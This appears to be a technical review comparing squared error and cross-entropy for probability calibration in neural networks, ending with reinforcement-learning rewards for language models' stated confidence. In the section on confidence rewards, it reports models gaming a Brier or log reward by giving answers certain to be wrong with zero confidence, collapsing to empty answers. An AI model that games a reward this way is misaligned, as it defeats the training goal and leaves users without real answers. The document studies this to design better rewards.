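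They prove one version of this argument. Suppose training minimises the expected squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as the number of layers, and a gentle adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. The gap then can't exceed λ, because otherwise the adjustment would lower the total. By the main theorem, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result for squared error without the penalty. For all but a few network sizes, the network with the lowest expected loss is well calibrated even within every large group of cases that a smaller network could pick out.

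Both results assume that training finds the minimum of the expected loss. Nobody has proved that gradient descent finds this minimum, that it acts as if it penalised complexity, or that it makes a simple adjustment whenever one would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues call the last idea "informal and speculative".

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when a certain family of adjustments can't lower the model's loss, but they have to assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

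If that assumption holds, a model should be calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. In their tests, pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any format. The results fit the theory, but they don't directly test the assumption about pretraining.

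### What memorisation does

The theorem concerns the expected loss on new cases. The training loss is almost equal to this when a model sees each of a huge number of examples once, but it can be very different when a network passes many times through a small dataset and memorises the labels.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the training data contain exactly one outcome for every possible input. A network that fits all the labels outputs values very close to 1 or 0, so its squared error and cross-entropy on the training data are both close to zero. But when new outcomes occur for the same inputs, the event happens in only 82% of the cases with an output near 1, and in 18% of those with an output near 0. The expected squared error on these new outcomes is about 0.18, twice what the true probabilities would give, and the expected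 cross-entropy grows without limit as the outputs approach 1 and 0.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) proves that, for this kind of idealised dataset, ECE equals 1 minus accuracy after full memorisation. Here the accuracy is 82%, so ECE is 0.18.

This does not show up in the training data, because every training case with an output of 1 is positive. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, therefore bound ECE on new data by ECE on the training data plus the gap between the two. In their experiments with cross-entropy, ECE on the training data stayed near zero, and the gap was no larger than the difference in error rates between training and test data. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a bound of the same form for the smooth calibration error.

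Carrell and colleagues followed one network as it learned to tell cars from trucks, training it 100 times on each of 10,000 images. After 608 batches, its test error was still above 20%, but it was well calibrated on both training and test images. By batch 992, most of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, and its calibration on test images was getting worse even though its test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, it had almost no training error, and its test ECE was close to its test error. Models trained just once on each of a million different images stayed well calibrated throughout.

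Calibration on the training data is not always this good. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network with cross-entropy on photographs in ten classes. Its training ECE rose at first and fell only later. With one optimiser, Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE remained high.

### Finite targets and infinite logits

In the idealised dataset, every input appears in training, so both losses lead to the same outputs. Most real test inputs are new, and on those the two losses can lead to different outputs. With a linear output, squared error has a finite target, while cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits further from zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a linear model can separate the two classes in the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy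 makes its weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

A simple example has one negative training case at x = −1 and one positive case at x = 1. The table shows the output for a new case at x = 0.2, using continuous gradient descent from zero weights.

| Training time | Squared error, linear output | Cross-entropy, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
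| 100 million | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The two labels are the only evidence in the data about x = 0.2, yet cross-entropy leads to near certainty there if training lasts long enough. Squared error settles at 0.60, which may not be the true probability either but does not become more extreme with further training.

This difference depends on the linear output. With a sigmoid, squared error also drives the logits towards infinity, though only about half as fast as cross-entropy.

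With many inputs and few cases, a linear model can separate the training data even when the outcomes are partly random. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues study this situation in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), assuming that the true probabilities follow a logistic model. If training with cross-entropy continues indefinitely, the outputs for new inputs go to 0 or 1. The mean squared difference between the outputs and the true probabilities then stays above a positive constant, and the expected cross-entropy on new data becomes infinite. By contrast, a linear regression model trained with squared error can, under certain conditions, fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well on new inputs.

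### When to stop training

The same model does much better if training stops early enough. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable stopping time, its outputs approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

Early stopping works partly by keeping the weights small. Wu and colleagues show that it produces weights similar in size and direction to those from training with a penalty on squared weights. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion about calibration for training with that penalty.

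Large networks have shown a similar pattern in recent experiments. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the image network ResNet-50 with cross-entropy for 200 epochs. Its ECE on validation data was lowest at epoch 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Images that had received low confidence at epoch 60 gradually received almost as much as the rest. An image transformer and a fine-tuned language model, Llama3-8B, also had their lowest ECE early. Stopping too soon is no better, since ResNet-50 had a higher ECE at epoch 40 than at epoch 200.

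Xie and colleagues propose saving a copy of the network early in training, then penalising the network as it trains further if its predictions depart from the copy's. They report better calibration than with earlier methods.

Developers usually stop training when the validation loss is lowest. Berta and colleagues argue that this is a compromise. The loss is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the predicted probabilities. In their experiments, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total minimised neither. Because calibration can be corrected after training, Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error.

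They estimate the refinement error with temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data. Halving the logits, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The scaling preserves accuracy and, for binary cases, their ranking. After each epoch, they fit this number and record the corrected validation loss. Choosing the epoch with the lowest corrected loss gave a better log score on test images than choosing the one with the lowest uncorrected loss, even when they applied temperature scaling to both final networks. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but the results on small datasets were less clear.

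Berta and colleagues suggest using the validation Brier score if developers don't want to fit a correction after every epoch. It reacts less than the log score to sharp changes in calibration error, so it can be better for deciding when to stop training, even if the training loss is cross-entropy.

### Correcting calibration afterwards

A correction must be fitted on data that the network did not train on, because a network that has memorised its labels already looks perfectly calibrated on the training set. The correction must also suit the type of error. Temperature scaling would do nothing for the logistic regression in the counterexample, because multiplying its logit by a constant only changes the slope, which is already optimal. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function to the outcomes, could recover the true probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 given enough data.

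Other methods fall between these two and have a few adjustable numbers. Affine scaling adds a constant to the rescaled logit, and quadratic scaling also adds a squared term. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared them on 104 binary datasets. Affine scaling was noticeably better than standard temperature scaling. Quadratic scaling was the best on average, but its advantage appeared only when there were enough cases to fit the correction.

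*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, judging each by how much it improves a proper score rather than by ECE. Smooth corrections did better than those that sort outputs into bins, and general-purpose machine-learning models were not competitive. Xie and colleagues caution that these kinds of corrections work poorly when new cases differ from the ones used to fit them.

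Since no correction can improve resolution, none can fully undo memorisation. In the memorisation example, replacing 1 with 0.82 and 0 with 0.18 makes the network perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error falls only from 0.18 to 0.148. The true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.09. The remaining error comes from inputs whose single training outcome was the unlikely one. No correction can separate these inputs from the others that received the same output.

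## Which loss gives better-calibrated networks in experiments?

Networks trained with cross-entropy were often overconfident, so researchers became interested in squared error as a way to improve calibration. Experiments comparing the two losses have given conflicting results, largely because researchers converted the outputs of networks trained with squared error into probabilities in different ways. When both losses were applied to softmax outputs, squared error gave slightly better calibration.

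### Overconfidence under cross-entropy

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared old and new networks on CIFAR-100. The average confidence of LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high, with an ECE of 16.5%. Most of the 19 combinations of network and dataset tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

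Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering its training cross-entropy by becoming more confident. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test cross-entropy rose. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) saw a similar rise in a ResNet-50 and traced it entirely to the images the network got wrong, on which it grew steadily more confident.

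Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks, and those with a weaker penalty on large weights, were less well calibrated, though they did not claim that these features caused the poorer calibration. They also did not test whether another training loss would have improved it.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that some newer designs, such as the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement.

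Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in still newer models. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an ECE of 9.4% because it was underconfident. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. *V-ECE* (2026) still describes deep networks as systematically overconfident and says that later designs only partly correct this. A training loss that lowers confidence would improve calibration in an overconfident network but worsen it in an underconfident one.

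### Two studies with opposite results

*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported better calibration with squared error on both image datasets it tested. *Cut your losses with squentropy* reported worse calibration with squared error in 26 of 32 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. The table shows examples from both papers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, text20 contains texts in 20 classes, and SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews.

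| Study | Dataset | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.97% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Squentropy study | MNIST | 1.6% | 75.0% |
| Squentropy study | text20 | 16.2% | 69.2% |
| Squentropy study | SST-2 | 6.7% | 19.8% |
| Squentropy study | CIFAR-100 (rescaled squared error) | 17.9% | 12.7% |

In every row, the two losses gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other. The MNIST network trained with squared error was right 97.7% of the time, so its ECE of 75% means its average confidence was about 23%.

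### How the readout lowered confidence

The squentropy study trained squared error on linear outputs, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. To measure calibration, it then passed these outputs through a softmax, which had played no part in training. If a network with C classes meets its targets exactly, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of

e / (e + C − 1).

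With ten classes this is 0.23, so even a perfect network would appear to have very low confidence. The paper itself gives this formula when explaining why squared error looked underconfident.

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so if no confidence exceeds the cap, ECE is at least the accuracy minus the cap.

| Dataset | Classes | Cap on confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cap | Reported ECE |
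|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 23.2% | 97.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| text20 | 20 | 12.5% | 80.8% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| text5 | 5 | 40.5% | 84.6% | 44.1% | 46.7% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 73.1% | 94.0% | 20.9% | 19.8% |

The cap accounts for nearly all of the reported error on these four datasets. The SST-2 figure is slightly below the minimum, which is possible because linear outputs can go above 1 or below 0 and so exceed the cap.

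These outputs already estimate the probabilities, so they need no softmax. If every output of the MNIST network were exactly 0 or 1, reading them directly would give an ECE of 2.3% rather than 75%. The same calculation for text20 gives 19.2%. Cross-entropy had an ECE of 1.6% on MNIST and 16.2% on text20, so removing the softmax closes most of the gap but doesn't show that squared error would have been better calibrated.

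The cap doesn't explain every result. On the two-class tasks QNLI and QQP, the language model BERT had ECEs of 4.2% and 2.8% after training with squared error, below the formula's minimums of 17.5% and 15.8%. Its confidence must have averaged at least 86%, which would require the two outputs to differ by about 1.8 rather than 1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ECE was 65.4% and the accuracy 67.0%. Underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 57% there, because the highest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%.

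The cap can also make a network look better calibrated than it is. On MRPC, one LSTM network had an accuracy of 71.7%, close to the two-class cap of 73.1%, and an ECE of 3.5%. If its outputs were all near 0 or 1, that low ECE would be a coincidence.

Rescaled squared error avoids the low cap because its target M for the correct class is larger. With M = 10 and 100 classes, the cap is 99.6%. But the softmax still distorts the probabilities. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their best outputs are 6 and 4, which the softmax turns into about 0.73 and 0.10. Dividing the outputs by 10 would recover 0.6 and 0.4. The better result for squared error on CIFAR-100 therefore depends partly on the choice of M.

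### The readout that squared error implies

Hu and colleagues used a readout that matches the loss. They represented each of the K classes by a vector of length 1, with all the vectors equally far apart, and trained the network's output vector f to match the vector of the correct class. The best output is then the average of the class vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Any two different class vectors have a dot product of −1/(K − 1), so the probability of class k, whose vector is vₖ, is

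pₖ = ((K − 1) f·vₖ + 1) / K.

With two classes, the vectors are −1 and 1, and the formula becomes the familiar (f + 1)/2.

This makes their study the better evidence on how well squared error estimates probabilities. They ran each experiment five times, and the differences in ECE were several times as large as the spread between runs. But they reported ECE for only one network on each dataset and did not recalibrate the networks trained with cross-entropy.

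### Squentropy

The squentropy loss combines the two approaches. If y is the correct class, it adds the average squared output of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy:

−log q_y + (1/(C − 1)) Σ fⱼ², with the sum over the incorrect classes.

Here q_y is the softmax probability of the correct class and fⱼ is the output for class j before the softmax. The added term keeps the outputs for incorrect classes near 0, whereas cross-entropy alone can keep pushing them down. In the experiments, the last layer's weights also stayed smaller than with cross-entropy.

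Squentropy had the lowest ECE of the three losses in 26 of the 32 tasks. Its cross-entropy term trains the softmax probabilities directly, so the softmax readout suits it far better than it suits squared error. The fair comparison is therefore with cross-entropy, which had a higher ECE than squentropy in 27 of the tasks and on 83 of 121 small tabular datasets.

These results don't mean that squentropy estimates true probabilities better in general, because its expected loss is not lowest there. With two classes and a true probability p for class 1, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero for each output gives

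f₁ = (p − q) / (2(1 − p)) and f₂ = −(p − q) / (2p).

The softmax probability q of class 1 is the sigmoid of f₁ − f₂, so it must satisfy

q = sigmoid((p − q) / (2p(1 − p))).

For p = 0.9 the solution is about 0.73, and for p = 0.99 it is about 0.94. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, squentropy would give underconfident probabilities for such events. It probably does well in the experiments because this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence of networks that fit their training labels too closely.

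### Comparisons with the same readout

A cleaner test keeps the softmax in both training and testing and changes only the loss. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) did this in *Generative Cross-Entropy* with a ResNet-50 and small training sets from three image collections, averaging over five random starts. The table also includes focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability of the correct class and γ is a positive number. This factor gives less weight to cases the network gets right with high confidence.

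| Dataset and number of training images | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 7.82% | 7.65% | 4.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 14.82% | 14.38% | 11.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 15.14% | 14.26% | 10.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 28.34% | 27.58% | 25.88% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5,000 | 23.00% | 22.07% | 18.23% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2,000 | 32.94% | 32.55% | 30.39% |

Squared error had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all six settings, but always by less than one percentage point. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A small gap makes sense, because both losses reward ever larger logits when used with a softmax. Absolute error did worse than both in every setting, as we would expect from a loss that favours outputs of 0 and 1.

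Focal loss did better than squared error in every setting, even though it is not a proper scoring rule. Mukhoti and colleagues also reported better calibration with focal loss than with either cross-entropy or squared error. As with squentropy, a loss whose minimum is not at the true probabilities can still improve calibration if it counteracts overconfidence. A lower ECE in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a loss better recovers the true probabilities.

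### Can squared error recover every probability?

Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for squared error. They prove that, with labels of −1 and 1, the largest error in the estimated probability at any input satisfies

max |(f(x) + 1)/2 − p(x)| = O(n^(−1/(4d − 2))),

with probability approaching 1 as the number of training cases n grows. Here d is the number of input features, and O means "at most of this order". This is stronger than a small average error, which would allow large errors on rare inputs.

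The proof first bounds the average squared error and then uses smoothness. If the estimate and the true probability both vary smoothly, the estimate can't be badly wrong at one input without also being wrong at many nearby inputs, which would raise the average.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The network has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only that layer's weights, with small steps and a suitable stopping time.
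- Training includes a penalty on squared weights, whose size depends on n and d.
- The true probability belongs to a class of smooth functions that such networks can represent.
- The trained network's complexity stays below a fixed limit as the data grow.
- The inputs are not too concentrated anywhere. The proof also requires that they are not too sparse in any region.

The limit on complexity is an assumption about the result of training, which the theorem does not prove. The bound also shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. Halving it takes 64 times as much data with two input features and about 275 billion times as much with ten, although the actual error may fall faster.

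Hu and colleagues claim that cross-entropy can't achieve the same result, because controlling a network's complexity usually keeps its logits between some limits −B and B. The output then can't exceed 1/(1 + exp(−B)), so some error always remains if the true probability is 1.

The argument is correct for a fixed limit B, but the error it describes may be tiny. It is at most 0.0067 when B = 5 and 0.000045 when B = 10. This error is zero if the network can reach every true probability, and a limit of 4.6 is enough for probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The limit could also rise as the data grow, which would shrink the error towards zero.

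In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) prove that gradient descent with early stopping can bring the expected cross-entropy of a network with one hidden layer arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. Since the excess over that minimum is at least twice the expected squared difference between the output and the true probability, the outputs also come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities on average. This doesn't guarantee a small error at every input, but it shows that training with cross-entropy can recover probabilities.

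Hu and colleagues' simulation favoured squared error. They trained networks on 8,000 points in a square, where the true probability varied in waves and reached both 0 and 1. In the run they describe in detail, the largest error was 0.188 with squared error and 0.287 with cross-entropy, although the two networks were almost equally accurate. The cap on logits is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would have to hold the logits between about −0.9 and 0.9 to cause an error of 0.287 on its own. Hu and colleagues chose the weight penalty for each loss by classification error, which may not have given the best probabilities for either loss.

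### Outputs below 0 or above 1

The linear readout can produce impossible probabilities. In Hu and colleagues' method with ten classes, an output equal to twice the target vector gives the correct class a probability of 1.9 and each of the others −0.1, although the ten values still sum to 1.

For a yes/no event, the simplest remedy for outputs below 0 or above 1 is to clip them to 0 or 1. Clipping never increases the squared error, because it moves these outputs closer to both possible outcomes. But every output above 1 becomes a predicted probability of 1, so if 2% of those predictions are wrong, the network is miscalibrated on them.

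With several classes, clipping can leave probabilities that don't add up to 1. For example, clipping outputs of 1.1, 0.1 and −0.2 gives 1, 0.1 and 0. Dividing these by their total gives 0.91, 0.09 and 0. Another method chooses the valid set of probabilities closest to the original outputs, which here is 1, 0 and 0. This can't increase the squared error, whichever class is correct, but it can again produce false certainty.

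A developer can avoid both problems by fitting a correction on held-out data. For example, affine scaling (or Platt scaling) can treat the raw output as a logit, so its result always lies between 0 and 1.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling corrected most of the overconfidence they had measured. This method rescales every logit by the same number and requires no change to the training loss.

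| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| 20 News (news articles) | Averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (news articles) | Averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that combines all the logits in a new weighted sum for each class, often did worse. It raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, where it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 validation images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction after training.

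All five of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks had an ECE of 2.3% or less after temperature scaling, compared with 6.8% for Hu and colleagues' network, which was trained with squared error and used without recalibration. The networks and training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recalibration can matter more than the choice of loss.

Temperature scaling would also have improved the calibration of the networks trained with squared error in the squentropy study. If the MNIST network's outputs were exactly 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, multiplying them by about 6 before the softmax would raise its confidence from 23% to 97.7%, matching its accuracy.

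The loss used to recalibrate a trained network seems to matter little. In *h-calibration* (2025), neither cross-entropy nor squared error was consistently better across 17 measures of calibration.

Like other corrections, temperature scaling can fail when new data differ from the validation data. Hekler and colleagues found this with photographs damaged by artificial blur, noise and other changes. At the highest level of damage, temperature scaling increased the ECE of one recent model, EVA, by 3.4 percentage points. EVA was underconfident on clean photographs, and the damage reduced its accuracy more than its confidence, so without scaling the gap between them shrank. Temperature scaling had raised its confidence to suit clean photographs, which made it overconfident on badly damaged ones.

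## Can the Brier score train language models to state their confidence?

Training with the Brier score can make a language model's stated confidence well calibrated on familiar kinds of question, with little loss of accuracy. Calibration also improves on unfamiliar questions, but large errors remain. Confidence Bench used the score only to grade models' stated confidence. Training with it is harder, because the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it has to predict.

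### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks the answers, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Let y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, q the confidence the model states in that answer, and p the probability that the answer is right.

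The usual reward is y. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on confidence, so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one stated with 10%. Saying "I don't know" also never has a higher expected reward than guessing, because even a wild guess might be right.

Replacing this reward with −(q − y)² creates a different problem, because a language model affects y by choosing its answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't change whether it rains. If the model states q = p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model can therefore get the maximum reward on every question by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

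Two earlier methods scored only the model's stated confidence. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a reward based on the Brier score, and *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025) used the log score with limits that keep it finite. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to a model that reasons before answering, with the Brier score as the only reward. When they trained the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they trained only the part that discusses and states confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%. Both tests used the Brier score, so they don't show whether it works better than the log score.

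### A reward for both accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the two rewards together:

reward = y − (q − y)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as for any yes/no event, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

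For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². This maximum rises with p, so the model also benefits from choosing a more reliable answer. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.27 when it states 90%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would reduce the highest possible expected reward to 0.09.

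*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the decisions of people with different tolerances for error. Suppose someone wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. We can express this by giving a right answer 1 − t points, a wrong answer −t and "I don't know" 0. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone with a threshold below q receives the answer, the average score is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the RLCR reward. Weighting thresholds equally also produces squared error in ordinary forecasting.

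### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

If we use the log score instead of the Brier score, a right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). The expected reward is still highest when q = p, but its value there is now p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log score |
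|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the expected reward is negative when p is between 0 and about 0.65. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

The cause is the penalty for being right with low confidence. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer gets a reward of 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30, while a wrong one gets −0.11. To remove the incentive to answer badly, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as for a wrong one at every confidence the model can state. A more reliable answer then has at least as high an expected reward at any fixed confidence, and adjusting the confidence to the new p can only increase it. Under RLCR, the reward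 for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, so the condition always holds.

With the unrestricted log score, no finite bonus for correctness is enough, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence q approaches 0. Limiting q makes the penalty finite, and giving the log score a smaller weight can then bring the penalty below the bonus. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which q stays between 1/203 and 202/203 and the log score has a weight of 1/log 202, or about 0.19. Without the smaller weight, the lowest permitted confidence would have to be about 27%.

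The Brier score can also fail if its weight is too large. With a weight of k, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative for small p whenever k exceeds 1. With k = 2, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

### How well does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets of other kinds, including trivia, mathematics and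 science.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no change in accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it more than halved ECE, but the remaining average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

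The low ECE on HotpotQA is also weak evidence that the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones well. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a constant confidence of 62.1% would have scored about 0.235.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematical problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other questions. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of the correctness-only model's. A version first trained on examples of careful analysis was better calibrated but got only 43.8% of the unfamiliar questions right, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

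RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by testing each HotpotQA model with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

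The reward made much more difference than the analysis, and including the analysis more than doubled the length of the RLCR model's responses on HotpotQA. However, the RLCR model wrote analyses during training, so the test doesn't show how well the reward would work if the model had never learned to write one.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. A follow-up method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the RLCR reward and also uses the confidence expressed during the reasoning.

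### Cross-entropy and squared error in separate classifiers

Another way to obtain a confidence is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Damani and colleagues trained such classifiers with both losses, which allows a direct comparison. Each classifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, read a question and the correctness-only model's response, and learned to predict whether the answer was right. The classifiers could not improve their scores by changing the answers, because another model had already written them.

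| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error | Brier, cross-entropy | Brier, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | Unfamiliar | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Unfamiliar | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The two losses were nearly equal on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, cross-entropy was clearly better after training on HotpotQA, and squared error was clearly better after training on mathematics. These opposite results give no reason to prefer either loss. Squared error was not consistently better even on the Brier score, which it directly minimises.

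RLCR had a lower ECE than both classifiers on unfamiliar questions, at 0.21 and 0.25, and it doesn't require running a second large model. But it also produces different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method of estimating confidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, calls for a test that compares training with proper scores against separate calibrators, using the same data, model and computing budget.

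### Brier and log rewards compared

Damani and colleagues first compared the two rewards on an artificial task designed to leave the model uncertain. A hidden process chose one of five options at random, with unequal probabilities. The model saw up to five past choices and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log reward, it answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no questions right.

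On HotpotQA, the log reward caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier reward. On unfamiliar questions, ECE was 0.21 for both. But the HotpotQA test questions all came with both relevant paragraphs, so this test could have missed a collapse that happens only when evidence is missing.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of selective failure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it separately on each dataset and compared accuracy under different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and DeepMath contains difficult mathematics.

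| Reward | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
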